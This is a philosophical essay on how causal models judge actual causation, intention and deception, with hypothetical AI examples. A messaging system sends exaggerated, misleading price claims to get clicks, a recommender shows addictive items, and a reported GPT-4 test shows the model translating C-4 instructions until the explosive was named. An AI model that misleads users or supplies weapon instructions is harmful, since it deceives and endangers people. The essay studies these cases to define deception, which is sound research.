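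He makes this precise with the ranking of worlds by normality, which lets clause 2(a) use only worlds at least as normal as the actual one. He proves that if an event is not a cause in M, it is not a cause in M′ either, provided that

1. M′ is a conservative extension of M;
2. the worlds we can reach by setting M's variables compare with the actual world in the same way in both rankings;
3. no world in which an added variable departs from its equation, given the actual setting of the exogenous variables, is as normal as the actual world.

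Suppose some test in M′ did make the event a cause. If every added variable had the value its equation gives, the same test would have worked in M. If any added variable had a different value, condition 3 rules out the world the test relies on.

However, a cause can stop being one when we add variables, as Billy's throw does when we add the variables for hits. For a single event, then, the answer can change at most once, from yes to no. A combination of events can become a cause and then stop being one, but after that it can't become a cause again. In Halpern's example, two scanners record a vote. At first one scanner's reading is a cause of the candidate's victory, so the minimality clause keeps the pair of readings from being one. After we add a variable, the single reading is no longer a cause, so the pair becomes one, until we add another variable and the pair stops being a cause too.

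Halpern admits that condition 3 is strong, since it amounts to assuming that what actually happened with the added variable was normal. Suppose a shopping assistant makes a false claim about a product to a buyer who has already read and believed the same claim in an obscure review. In a model without a variable for the review, the buyer believes the claim whatever the assistant does, so the assistant's claim is not a cause. Now suppose we add a variable for whether the buyer read the review. Few buyers do, so a world with neither the review nor the assistant's claim is at least as normal as the actual one. Condition 3 therefore fails, and the assistant's claim becomes a cause of the false belief.

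The condition also has to treat old and new variables differently. In any world other than the actual one, at least one variable departs from its equation, so a modeller who applied condition 3 to every variable would find no causes. Two people who start from different models may therefore end up with the same variables and equations but different rankings. The theorem makes verdicts more stable, but only by relying on a second choice by the modeller.

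### Two cures for the poison case

M₁, the simple model of the poisoning case, has the same equation as the three-variable rock model, yet most people deny that the antidote saved the victim. Halpern and Hitchcock's solution works if a modeller ranks every world with poison below the actual one, which their own ranking did not do. Blanchard and Schaffer instead add a variable N for neutralisation, with N = min(A, 1 − X₁) and B = max(X₁, N).

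| Model | Is the antidote a cause of survival? | Is the assassin's restraint a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| simple model | yes | yes |
| simple model with poison ranked as abnormal | no | no |
| model with N | no | yes |

Both fixes solve the problem with the antidote, but they give different verdicts on the assassin. Testing whether her restraint is a cause requires imagining poison in the coffee, which the ranking doesn't allow, so under the ranking nothing in the model causes the victim to survive. With N added, her restraint is a cause, which seems the better result if we think the victim is alive because she held back.

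The two solutions also respond differently to changes in custom. Halpern asks whether we would feel differently in a world where poisoning was common or accepted. In that world, the ranking would no longer rule out the antidote as a cause, even though this cup contained no poison, but the extra variable N still would. He considers adding the variable arguably the better solution.

Halpern disagrees with Blanchard and Schaffer's conclusion that normality is dispensable. In an example he takes from Jonathan Livengood, the Republican wins easily in a heavily Republican district. Jill, who normally votes Democrat, stays home out of disgust. Jack, who normally votes Republican, stays home because his side is sure to win. In the simple model, both abstentions are causes of the victory, since either person's vote for the Democrat could have been decisive if enough others had switched. If we count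 it as highly abnormal for Jack to vote Democrat, only Jill's abstention is a cause. Halpern also notes that nobody has proved that extra variables can always replace normality.

Gallow (2022), in *How to Trace a Causal Process*, gives two cases that extra variables seem less able to separate. In the first, a British agent supplies poison that kills a president, and an American agent who sees this abandons a plan to use explosives. In the second, a tornado drives Aunt Em into a storm cellar and destroys her house, and she survives. The equations for the two cases match exactly, yet the British agent caused the death, while the tornado did not cause Aunt Em to survive. Neither model depends on far-fetched possibilities, and Gallow notes that one could imagine simple networks of neurons that these models would describe completely. He concludes that a theory also needs to distinguish default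 values, which represent states that persist if left alone, from deviant values, which represent departures from those states.

### Theories that depend less on the choice of variables

Some philosophers don't consider it a flaw that causation depends on the choice of variables. James Woodward defined causation relative to a set of variables in 2003, but in 2008 he removed this relativity from his most general notion of a cause. *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022) defends this relativity.

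Gallow's *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021) is the most developed attempt to eliminate this dependence on the choice of model. An earlier draft, *Causation, Production, and Dependence* (2018), requires that all correct models containing C and E agree on whether C caused E. It then gives two rules for removing variables from a correct model.

- We may fix an exogenous variable at its actual value and drop it if every remaining equation still allows its variable to take all its values. For example, if a match lights when someone strikes it in the presence of oxygen, we may leave out the oxygen when there is some. If there is none, leaving it out would give a model in which the match never lights and striking it appears irrelevant.
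- We may drop an intermediate variable if it has one parent and at most one child, the parent does not also affect the child directly, and the remaining equations pass the same test.

These rules do not allow us to shrink M₁ to M₀, because fixing X₁ at 1 would leave B stuck at 1. They also do not allow us to drop "Billy's rock hits", because it has two parents. Models therefore agree partly because small models that give a different verdict are not counted as correct.

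Roughly, under Gallow's new definition, C causes E if both have deviant values and a chain of dependence links them. A further condition covers cases where one variable on the chain also affects a later one by a second route. Gallow proves that dropping or restoring a removable variable never changes the definition's verdict.

A drawback of Gallow's theory is that when lightning and a match are each enough to start a fire, neither is a cause by itself, and only the two together are. Gallow lets readers who dislike this count each part of a joint cause as a cause. In *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, Andreas and Günther call his theory the strongest competitor to their own, which does not rely on counterfactual dependence. They think that if Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a window together, each thrower is clearly responsible for the damage.

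Prevention is harder for Gallow's theory to handle. Suppose a guard stops a thief, and a second guard would have stopped him if the first had not. Many people would say that the first guard kept the jewels safe. On Gallow's theory she did not cause their safety, because removing variables by his two rules gives this case the same equations as one where a falling boulder makes a hiker duck. The boulder did not cause the hiker to survive, so a theory whose verdicts stay the same when variables are removed this way must also hold that the guard did not cause the jewels to be safe.

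The modeller also has to decide which values are defaults. Bob promises to water Alice's plant, and her other neighbour, Carlos, makes no such promise. Neither waters it, and it dies. If breaking a promise is deviant, Bob's failure to water the plant caused its death and Carlos's did not. Two people who disagree about the defaults can therefore reach opposite verdicts from the same equations.

Gallow has since given up full invariance. In the 2022 paper he describes two games played by Muppets. In the first, Fozzie Bear and Crazy Harry have switches set in opposite positions, and $1,000,000 burns unless the switches end up aligned. Fozzie flips his to save the money, and then Harry, who wants an explosion, flips his too. In the second, Kermit and Miss Piggy each control a bomb, and the money burns if exactly one bomb is active. Kermit activates his, so Piggy, who would otherwise have activated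 hers, does nothing. Kermit seems to have caused the money to burn, but Fozzie does not. Yet if we drop the variable for Piggy's bomb, as the 2018 rules allow, the two games have the same equations and the same defaults.

His new theory distinguishes the two cases by tracing consequences forward from the cause. We must include every deviant consequence but may leave out default ones. A later event counts as an effect only if it depends jointly on all the included consequences that are its parents. In Fozzie's game, both flips are deviant, so we must include them, and the money still burns if we undo both. Piggy's inactive bomb is a default, so we may leave it out, and the fire then depends on Kermit's bomb.

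In the new theory, adding a removable intermediate variable can reveal new causes but never removes an old one. Gallow proves the same for variables without parents. Halpern, by contrast, guarantees that a conservative extension meeting his conditions on normality never turns a non-cause into a cause, though it can turn a cause into a non-cause.

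## How the verdict on intention depends on the variables

Adding variables to a causal model can turn a cause into a non-cause and back again any number of times. Verdicts on intention are more stable, because a conservative extension can add to what an agent intends but never remove anything from it. However, splitting one variable into two can make an intention disappear. Both results follow from the exact form of the definition of intention.

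### The definition step by step

Under the informal test that Ward, MacDermott and colleagues use, an agent intends an outcome if it would have decided differently had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Their exact definition uses sets of variables and sets of settings, because an agent can have several reasons for a decision, none sufficient by itself, and can intend an outcome in some circumstances but not in others. A setting is one assignment of values to all the exogenous variables. The war game has two settings, one where the army is strong and one where it is weak.

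Suppose an agent follows policy π. It intentionally causes an outcome of the variable O in setting e if

1. there is a set Y of variables that includes O, and for each variable in Y a set of settings, with e among the settings for O;
2. the reference set, a list of policies the agent could have followed instead, contains a policy π̂ that would on average be at least as good as π if each variable in Y were sure to take, in its chosen settings, the value that π gives it;
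3. no smaller choice passes, so that if we remove any variable from Y, or any setting from a variable's set, π̂ is worse than π again.

Condition 2 is the inequality E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U with Y fixed as under π], where E is the average over settings and U is the agent's total utility. The model normally represents the world as the agent believes it to be. A behavioural version, which Ward, MacDermott and colleagues tried out on GPT-4, depends only on whether the agent would change its policy.

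Condition 3 excludes side effects. Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If he were guaranteed the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. Guaranteeing both the money and the car's destruction would also stop him, but guaranteeing the money alone is enough, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

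The same condition removes settings in which the agent makes no difference. For example, a spy wants submarines to sail into a minefield and signals the minefield's direction to them. When a signal does not arrive, the submarine picks a direction at random. If it picks the minefield, the spy has not intentionally caused this, because guaranteeing that outcome in that setting would change nothing.

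### The earlier definition

This definition builds on one in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), which has two stages. The first determines which variables an agent intends to affect, using nearly the same test as the one above, except that it fixes each variable in every setting at once. In the second, the agent intends a particular value of such a variable if the value is a possible result of the action and no other possible value has a higher expected utility. For example, if a surgeon operates on a patient with lung cancer and the patient dies, the surgeon intended to affect whether the patient lived but did not intend the death, because the best possible value was a cure.

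Ward, MacDermott and colleagues raise an objection using the example of a recommender algorithm that receives a reward of 1 whenever the user watches. Each user is equally likely to prefer comedy or drama, and the algorithm knows which. It can show something that matches the user's preference or something addictive that everyone watches, and it always shows the addictive item. If users were certain to watch whatever it showed, other policies would get as much reward, so the algorithm intends them to watch.

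Now suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running. The algorithm earns an especially high reward when this happens but cannot influence who falls asleep. On the older definition, the algorithm intends only this best outcome, not the ordinary viewing it brings about. The newer definition gives the opposite answer, which is clearly better. It does so because a guarantee makes no difference for sleeping users and condition 3 drops them.

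Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had noticed part of the problem. They found it strange to say that someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize, and suggested that "hopes" is often the better word when an action's results are uncertain.

### Whatever an agent intends, it causes

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues prove (Theorem 7) that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own causal model. They use a later version of the Halpern-Pearl definition of actual causation, in which one may hold other variables fixed only at their actual values.

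Ward, MacDermott and colleagues do not use even this much freedom in their proof, and hold nothing fixed. They argue that the outcome must differ under the alternative policy, because otherwise guaranteeing the outcome would change nothing and condition 3 would remove it. The decision would then always pass the ordinary but-for test, so they infer that an agent never intentionally causes something that would have happened whatever it did.

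This step is sound when the agent has a single reason, but it can fail when she has two and one affects the other. Suppose Billy throws his rock only if Suzy does not throw hers. A broken bottle is worth 6 to Suzy, sparing Billy's sore arm is also worth 6, and throwing reduces her total by 2. If she throws, she gets 6 + 6 − 2 = 10. If she holds back, Billy breaks the bottle and she gets 6. She would still get 6 if she held back and only the broken bottle were guaranteed, or if only Billy's rest were guaranteed, since the bottle would then stay whole. If both were guaranteed, holding back would give her 12, which is more than she gets by throwing. By the definition she therefore intends both, although the bottle would have broken anyway.

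The theorem is still true. If we hold Billy's arm at rest, as it actually was, the bottle doesn't break unless Suzy throws, so her throw is an actual cause. The current proof holds no variables fixed, but it works in general if we hold fixed the other variables in the minimal set.

### Adding a variable can create an intention but not remove one

Alice gives money to charity. The gift costs her 2, but she values helping people at 6 and saving tax at 5, so giving is worth 9 in total and keeping the money is worth 0. This example simplifies one by Ward, MacDermott and colleagues in which Alice also wants to impress her friends.

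Suppose a model has a variable for whether people get help but none for the tax saving, which enters Alice's utility directly as a consequence of giving. If people were sure to get help anyway, keeping the money would be worth 6 to Alice and giving it would be worth 9. She would still give, so the verdict is that she does not intend to help anyone. Adding a variable for the tax saving changes the verdict.

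| Guaranteed while Alice keeps her money | Utility | At least 9? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no |
| help | 6 | no |
| tax saving | 5 | no |
| help and tax saving | 11 | yes |

The set in the last row passes and no smaller set does, so Alice intends both to help and to save tax. The larger model is a conservative extension of the smaller one, because Alice's utility for each combination of giving and helping is the same in both models.

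A conservative extension cannot make an intended outcome unintended, as long as the utilities, the policies and the reference set stay the same. Suppose an agent intends O in the smaller model because O belongs to some minimal set Y. The larger model contains all the variables in Y, and experiments on them have the same results as before. Guaranteeing Y therefore still makes π̂ good enough, and guaranteeing any smaller part of Y still does not, so Y remains minimal and the agent still intends O. New variables can change the verdict only by making new sets available, one of which may be minimal and include an outcome that belonged to no minimal set before.

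As a model is conservatively extended, then, the verdict on any given outcome can change at most once, from "not intended" to "intended". A finding of intention in a small, accurate model still holds in any conservative extension, but a finding of no intention may arise only because the model leaves out one of the agent's other reasons.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a similar reversal. A student studies, at a cost of 1, to get good grades worth 10 and, through them, a job worth 10. She would stop studying if the grades were guaranteed, because the job follows from them, but not if only the job were guaranteed. She therefore intends the grades but not the job, which seems wrong, since she wants both equally. Suppose we add a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades, and she values that instead of the grades themselves. Accomplishment and the job then form a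 minimal set of outcomes that would stop her studying if guaranteed, so she intends the job as well as the grades.

### Which alternatives the agent is compared with

The modeller also chooses the reference set, the alternatives with which an action is compared. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner introduced it because comparing an action with every alternative gives odd results. For example, Daniel, a philanthropist, can fund a programme that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either programme has an overhead of 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 8. If someone guaranteed the 5 schools, the other programme would be worth 9 and he would switch. If someone guaranteed only the 4 clinics, he would keep his choice. By this test he intends to support schools but not clinics. If we compare his choice only with doing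 nothing, he intends to support both.

Comparing an action only with doing nothing is also a problem, because it can miss some of what the agent intends. For example, an agent can save either George or both Tom and Jim, but saving Tom and Jim would ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and any rescue lowers his utility by 1. Saving George is therefore worth 9 to him and saving the other two 8.5, so he saves George. He intends only to save George if the reference set contains only doing nothing, but he also intends to protect his shoes if it includes saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including both the default action and the one society regards as moral, and they accept that people may disagree about the right model.

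Ward, MacDermott and colleagues keep the reference set but test one alternative at a time. Read literally, their definition lets a larger reference set add intentions but not remove them, so Daniel intends to support both schools and clinics as long as the set includes doing nothing. The verdict still depends on which alternatives the modeller leaves out. If the recommender's only alternative is to match each user's preference, the algorithm intends nothing under this definition. Matching preferences already earns as much as showing addictive items, so the smallest guarantee needed to make it as good is an empty one.

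Comparing Alice's gift with a different alternative can also make up for a missing variable. Suppose she could give the same amount to a charity that saves her the same tax but helps nobody. This option would be worth 5 − 2 = 3, and guaranteeing help would raise its value to 9, the same as her actual gift. By this comparison, Alice intends to help, even in the model without a tax variable, and does not intend to save tax.

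### Splitting a variable can remove an intention

Suppose a shop's messaging system can send a plain message or an exaggerated one. The exaggerated message makes the user feel urgency and falsely believe that the price is the lowest of the year. Only the urgency makes the user click. A click adds 1 to the system's utility and exaggerating subtracts 0.1, so the exaggerated message has a utility of 0.9 and the plain message has a utility of 0.

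Suppose the modeller uses one variable for the user's state of mind, with four values that combine urgent or calm with misinformed or not. If the user would always be urgent and misinformed, the plain message would be worth 1, which is more than 0.9. By this test, the system therefore intends a state that includes the false belief. With separate variables for urgency and belief, the test gives a different answer.

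| Guaranteed while the system sends the plain message | Utility | At least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | no |
| false belief | 0 | no |
| urgency | 1 | yes |
| urgency and false belief | 1 | yes, but larger than necessary |

Urgency is enough by itself, so the belief is in no minimal set and becomes a side effect. This does not contradict the result about conservative extensions, because the split model drops the combined variable. If a modeller kept that variable alongside its two parts, the system would still intend the combined state, but the model would break the rule that variables must be distinct.

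Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same pattern in a version of the trolley problem. An agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a side track that loops back to the main one. The trolley hits a man on the side track and stops before it reaches five other people. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the death, the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him, whereas if it has a single variable for both, the agent intends the death. They think the single variable is appropriate if the agent cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

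### What this does to a verdict of deception

Deception requires the system to intend the user's decision, here the click, rather than the false belief. The system intended the click in both models, because the plain message with a guaranteed click would be worth 1. But this user does not believe the false claim in the sense of acceptance, since they click out of urgency and would click even if they knew the truth. So, with respect to the click, the system has misled the user about the price without deceiving them.

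The choice of variables can reverse this verdict too. Suppose the false belief also makes the user stop comparing prices, which gains the system nothing. If the model treats clicking and comparing as separate decisions, the system intends the click, but only the comparing shows that the user accepts the claim, so no single decision meets both conditions. If the model instead treats "click and stop comparing" as one decision, guaranteeing that decision would make the plain message worth 1, so the system intends it. A user who knew the truth would have clicked and gone on comparing, which is a different decision, so the user accepts the false claim. The system makes the claim whether or not it is true, so it does not accept the claim itself. All three conditions for deception therefore hold.

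The verdict also depends on the reference set. Suppose the system could have sent a truthful message with a countdown, which would produce the same urgency and the same click but carry a penalty of 0.2, reducing its value to 0.8. Guaranteeing the click, the urgency or the belief does not raise that value, because the click happens anyway. If this message is the only alternative, the verdict in both models is that the system intends none of these things and does not deceive. Yet a salesman who lies because the truth would take slightly more effort is surely still trying to make the sale. Comparing a bluff with the honest policy revealed the intention in the war game, but a similar comparison hides it here, so a modeller should include at least one alternative that does not achieve the outcome in question.

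### The problem of closeness

Moral philosophers faced the splitting problem long before anyone put it in a causal model. The doctrine of double effect holds that causing a harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end is sometimes permissible, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. The usual example contrasts two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while the tactical bomber destroys a factory, knowing that the raid will kill as many civilians nearby.

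In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) saw that the doctrine needs a limit on how finely one may divide what an agent aims at. In her example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, and the potholers trapped behind him will drown unless they use dynamite. They might claim that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, not to kill him. Foot thought defenders of the doctrine would rightly reject this excuse because killing him and blowing him into pieces are too close, but would have considerable difficulty saying what counts as close.

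In *Morality and Consequences*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed to identify intentions by asking each bomber whether he would have been less likely to go ahead had he believed that no civilians would die. He found that the answers distinguish the two men only on one reading of the question. If they change no other beliefs, both would go ahead, since one still expects morale to fall and the other still expects to destroy the factory. If they also revise their beliefs about the causes of the deaths, both would call off the raid, since no deaths would mean that the bombs had missed. The answers differ if they revise only their beliefs about the effects of the deaths. An intervention in a causal model works the same way, changing a variable's effects but not its causes.

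Bennett then applied the question more strictly. To lower morale, the terror bomber needs the civilians' bodies to be inoperative only until the war ends. Whether they stay that way afterwards makes no difference to his plan, so he does not intend it, and therefore does not intend anyone to die. Bennett thought this conclusion absurd but could find no account of intention that avoided it. In a causal model, the bomber's case has the same structure as the exaggerated message, with "inoperative until the war ends" in place of urgency and "inoperative afterwards" in place of the false belief.

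The agent's psychology may limit how finely outcomes can be split. Bennett discusses Gilbert Harman's suggestion that someone who has never separated two outcomes in thought does not intend one without the other. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner make a similar remark about the agent who cannot imagine a hit without a death. But Bennett replies to Harman that a moment's reflection is enough to draw the distinction, so a thoughtful bomber would still not intend to kill.

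Warren Quinn tried to avoid the question of closeness. On his version of the doctrine, what matters is whether people are harmed because the agent deliberately involves them in something that serves the agent's purpose. The terror bomber involves the civilians in this way, whether or not he strictly intends their deaths. In *Quinn on Double Effect*, Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993) reply with a counterexample. Jack lies to Sam to get him out of the library so that Jack can ask Mary for a date, and Sam drives off and dies in an accident with a drunk driver. Quinn's test treats Jack like the terror bomber. One could require that the harm come from exactly the aspect of the involvement that served the purpose, but this also excuses the terror bomber, who needed the civilians only to appear dead. The exaggerated message raises the same difficulty, because the false belief comes from reading the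 message, which the system wanted the user to do, but not from the urgency, which was the part that served its purpose.

Pruss (2006), in *Plans and their Accomplishment*, replaces what the agent intends with what the agent accomplishes. A man who shoots the first mammal he sees in a zoo, knowing that it is the zookeeper, may intend only the death of a mammal. He still accomplishes the zookeeper's death, because the two deaths are the same. This may settle the terror bomber's case, if the civilians' becoming inoperative and their dying are a single event. It does not help with the message, because urgency and a false belief are two effects of one cause. On Pruss's view, a person does not accomplish an action's further effects if they were outside the plan.

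One could instead count every sufficiently close effect as intended. But *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) points out that someone who can stop an attacker only by a lethal blow may then also intend to kill, which many defenders of the doctrine deny. Indirect intent, a broader legal notion, covers the almost certain side effects of what a person directly intends. If we extend it to the almost certain effects of the chosen act, the messaging system intends the false belief even when the variables are split, because it can expect the false belief as surely as the urgency. But the tactical bomber would then intend the civilian deaths too. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues chose to define only direct intent.

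The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that no clear resolution has emerged. The rule that a causal model should leave out far-fetched possibilities offers a partial one. Nobody survives being blown into small pieces, and bodies destroyed by bombs do not recover after the war, so a modeller who follows the rule has no reason to use two variables in either case. With one variable, the potholers and the terror bomber intend to kill. Urgency often arises without a false belief, for example from a truthful countdown, so the model of the messaging system keeps two variables, and the system does not intend the false belief.

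These verdicts match most people's judgments about the two killings, but moral views may influence which possibilities a modeller takes seriously. The Encyclopedia describes research by Joshua Knobe showing that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Diverting a trolley onto one workman to spare a rare wildflower has the same causal structure as diverting it onto him to save five people, yet some people say that the agent intended his death only in the wildflower case. If modellers merge variables because they disapprove of an action, their disapproval shapes the verdict on intention that is supposed to justify that disapproval.

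## One act under several descriptions

Splitting an outcome into two variables can make an intention disappear. Describing the act raises a similar problem, because one act can have many true descriptions, and the agent may have acted intentionally under some but not others. Anyone who asks why an AI system did something has already chosen a description of what it did.

### The man at the pump

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into the tank that supplies a house. Someone has poisoned the source. The people in the house control a great state and are exterminating the Jews, and the poisoner has told the man that if they die, good men will come to power. The man is moving his arm, contracting certain muscles, pumping water, filling the tank, poisoning the inhabitants, clicking out a rhythm with the pump, and casting a shadow that looks like a face on a rockery.

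For Anscombe these are all descriptions of one action, which is intentional only under some of them. To find out which, we ask the man for his reason with the question "Why are you doing that?" In the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, if we ask why he is poisoning the inhabitants, he can say that he wants to bring good men to power. If we ask why he is tapping out that rhythm, he says he did not realise he was, so the act is not intentional under that description. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a series of such questions also puts the descriptions in order. He moves his arm to pump water, and he pumps water to fill the tank.

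People can be unaware of a description of their own act in two ways. A man sawing a plank may not notice that his saw squeaks, and he may not know that the plank belongs to Smith. Making the squeak is part of what he is doing, but sawing Smith's plank, Anscombe says, is not something he does besides sawing the plank. In a causal model, the squeak would be an effect of the sawing, while the plank's owner would be a circumstance that the sawing does not change.

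Ward and colleagues define the intention *with which* someone acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes this from intending to do something in the future and from doing something intentionally. To apply Ward and colleagues' definition to "poisoning the inhabitants", a modeller needs a variable for whether the inhabitants are poisoned.

Suppose the effort of pumping lowers the man's utility by 1 and a full tank raises it by 3. Pumping is then worth 2 to him. If the tank were sure to fill anyway, resting would be worth 3, so he intends to fill it. If only the deaths were guaranteed, resting would be worth 0, so he does not intend them, even if he knows about the poison. Now suppose he gets nothing for the tank but values the deaths at 5. Pumping is worth 4, and resting would be worth 5 if either the deaths or the full tank were guaranteed, since the poisoned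 water would kill the inhabitants anyway. He therefore intends both. His arm movements and the equations for the tank and the deaths are the same in both cases.

### One act or many

Donald Davidson also held that such cases involve one act. In "Agency" (1971), which appears in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), he points out that Hamlet intentionally kills the man behind the arras but does not intentionally kill Polonius. Since Polonius is the man behind the arras, there is only one killing. Sorting acts into intentional and unintentional ones would therefore be a mistake, because this killing would belong in both groups.

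For Davidson, a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description. If a naval officer presses a button to summon a steward with tea, but the button fires a torpedo that sinks the *Bismarck*, he has sunk the *Bismarck* because he pressed the button intentionally. If a wave throws him against the button, he is not the agent of the sinking. Once someone has done one thing intentionally, we can extend the description of that act to include its effects. A man who flicks a switch by moving his finger also lights the room and alerts a prowler. Davidson, following Joel Feinberg, calls this the accordion effect.

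Alvin Goldman argued in 1970 that the man at the switch performs several acts. The lecture notes *Act individuation and basic acts* (2004) set out his main arguments, one of which is that if two acts are really one, whatever is true of one must be true of the other. When John, who is tense, answers the phone with a loud "hello", his tension causes him to say "hello" loudly, but not to say "hello", which he would have done anyway. Goldman also argues that a man may kill someone by pulling a trigger, but he does not pull the trigger by killing someone. Since nothing can stand in a one-way relation like this to itself, Goldman concludes that the killing and the pulling are two acts.

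Davidson's defenders can reply that some of these claims only sound odd. Suppose John's piano playing wakes Smith and puts Jones to sleep. It sounds wrong to say that John's putting Jones to sleep woke Smith, but on their view it did, because putting Jones to sleep was the same act as playing the piano. They can also object that, on Goldman's theory, a person who flips a switch performs a huge number of acts.

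Neither Davidson's view nor Goldman's allows a causal model to have an arrow from "he flips the switch" to "he turns on the light". On Davidson's view, the arrow would make an event cause itself. On Goldman's view, flipping the switch causes the light to go on, but it *generates* the act of turning on the light rather than causing it. Both views are therefore compatible with a model that has one decision variable, for whether he flips the switch, and one outcome variable, for whether the light is on.

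The dispute matters more when a modeller chooses the decision variable's values. John's tension makes no difference to his decision if the only values are "hello" and "silence", but it does if they are "silence", "quiet hello" and "loud hello". For a chatbot that misleads a customer, the values may likewise be just "answer" and "silence", or they may separate truthful answers from misleading ones. For Davidson, these two variables describe the same event at different levels of detail. For Goldman, the chatbot performed two acts, answering and answering misleadingly, so the modeller must say which one the verdict is about.

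### Louis and his uncle

Louis sets out to kill his uncle. On the way he becomes so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Ward and colleagues, who take the case from the philosophical literature, say that Louis did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over, and did not intend to run over the pedestrian at all. They draw one causal model of the world as Louis believes it to be, in which his uncle and the pedestrian are different people, and another of the world as it is, in which they are the same person.

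The two models can give opposite verdicts. Suppose Louis decides whether to hit the pedestrian or brake, and consider only what happens on the road. His uncle's death is worth 10 to him and a stranger's death is worth −5. In the model of the world as it is, the pedestrian is his uncle, so hitting him is worth 10 and braking is worth 0. If the man were sure to die anyway, braking would also be worth 10, so Louis intends the death. In the model of his beliefs, the pedestrian is a stranger, so hitting him is worth −5. Braking is already better without guaranteeing any outcome, so Louis intends none.

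Louis decided to drive to his uncle's house. He did not decide to hit anyone, just as Davidson's officer did not decide to fall against the button. Suppose we make the drive his decision and use a single variable for whether his uncle dies that day. Under the model of the world as it is, Louis then counts as intentionally causing the death, because he would have stayed at home if the death were sure to happen. This verdict is wrong, since his uncle died in an accident. We can avoid it by using Louis's own model, with separate variables for a death at the house and a death on the road. He expects the drive to lead to a death at the house, so he intends that death, which never happens.

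Louis's own model has separate variables for his uncle's death and the pedestrian's death, although they are the same event. A model of the world must not have two variables for one event, because its variables have to be distinct, but a model of someone's beliefs has to allow it, because people can mistake one person for two. This lets a causal model represent Anscombe's point, with an act counting as intentional under a description only if the agent's own model can represent it that way.

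### What GPT-4 was translating

An AI system's causal model, if it has one, is hard to discover, so Ward and colleagues also define a behavioural version of intention. This version uses a model of the world as it is and does not require knowing the system's utilities. A system behaviourally intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome, alone or as part of a minimal set of outcomes, would change the system's policy. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural definition agrees with the original if the system would choose a best policy under every intervention and keeps to a policy only when it is strictly better than the alternatives.

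They first apply the test to agents that other researchers trained to play CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is normally at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of one such agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end, so getting the coin alone was not its reason for going there. An agent trained with coins in many places stopped heading for the end once the coin was in front of it, so by this test it did intend to get the coin.

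They then tried the test on GPT-4, a leading language model at the time but now several generations old. They gave it a prompt, changed the prompt so that some outcome had already happened or was about to happen, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed.

| Prompt | First reply | Change to the prompt | New reply | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User may be having a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin | Call emergency services; do not treat yourself | An ambulance is on its way | Chew an aspirin, unless allergic | GPT-4 intended the user to get emergency help |
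| GPT-4 has the goal of making the user say "banana" | Hints at a long yellow fruit | User says "banana" | Agrees that it is a great choice | It intended the user to say "banana" |
| Same goal | Same hints | User says "apple" | Keeps hinting at a banana | It did not intend the user to say "apple" |
| User asks for a translation of French instructions for making the explosive C-4 | Translates them | User adds that they already know how to make C-4 | Refuses | It intended the user to know how to make C-4 |

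The last verdict is surprising, and Ward and colleagues offer two readings. Perhaps GPT-4 had not recognised what it was translating, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle, and it refused when the user named C-4 because it then understood the situation. On this reading, it did not intend to teach anyone to make explosives. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have known all along what the text described. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and harmless, and the explicit mention of C-4 may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In that case, Ward and colleagues say, it may have taught the user intentionally.

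The test cannot distinguish these readings because the added sentence both stated that the user already had the knowledge and named the substance. An intervention is supposed to set one variable and affect others only through it, but a sentence in a prompt can also give the model other information.

A tester could separate the two effects with two prompts, one that names C-4 without saying what the user knows, and one that says the user already knows what the text explains without naming C-4. If GPT-4 refused only the first prompt, the user's knowledge would not be what changed its behaviour, and there would be no evidence that it had intended the user to learn anything. That would discredit the surprising verdict, but we would expect this result under either reading, so it would not help us choose between them. Asking GPT-4 what the text was about would not settle the matter either, because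 a model may work out the subject when asked without having done so while translating. We would need evidence about what it represented at the time.

The form of the reply is another reason to doubt the verdict. When an ambulance was on the way, GPT-4 dropped advice that was no longer needed. If a translator wanted the user to know how to make C-4 and then learned that the user already knew, they would find the translation pointless but would have no reason to say they can't help with it. The behavioural definition counts any change of policy as evidence of intention, whatever the new policy is.

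### Tokens, messages and episodes

In the banana game, Ward and colleagues treat one whole message as GPT-4's decision. They could instead have treated each token as a decision, or each tool call (a command that other software carries out for the model), or a whole episode (everything the model does from the start of a task to the end). Their definition covers only causal models with one decision variable, and they leave the case of several decisions to future work.

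A language model acts only by producing tokens, so these are the best candidates for its basic acts, as bodily movements are for Davidson. Goldman's idea that one act can generate another fits the model's other acts well. By producing some tokens, a model causes a computer to delete a file. Other tokens count as a promise or a final answer because people or software treat them that way. But single tokens are awkward decision variables for judging deception, since a user usually responds to a whole message. Changing one token in the middle of a false sentence while keeping the others also often produces nonsense rather than an honest alternative.

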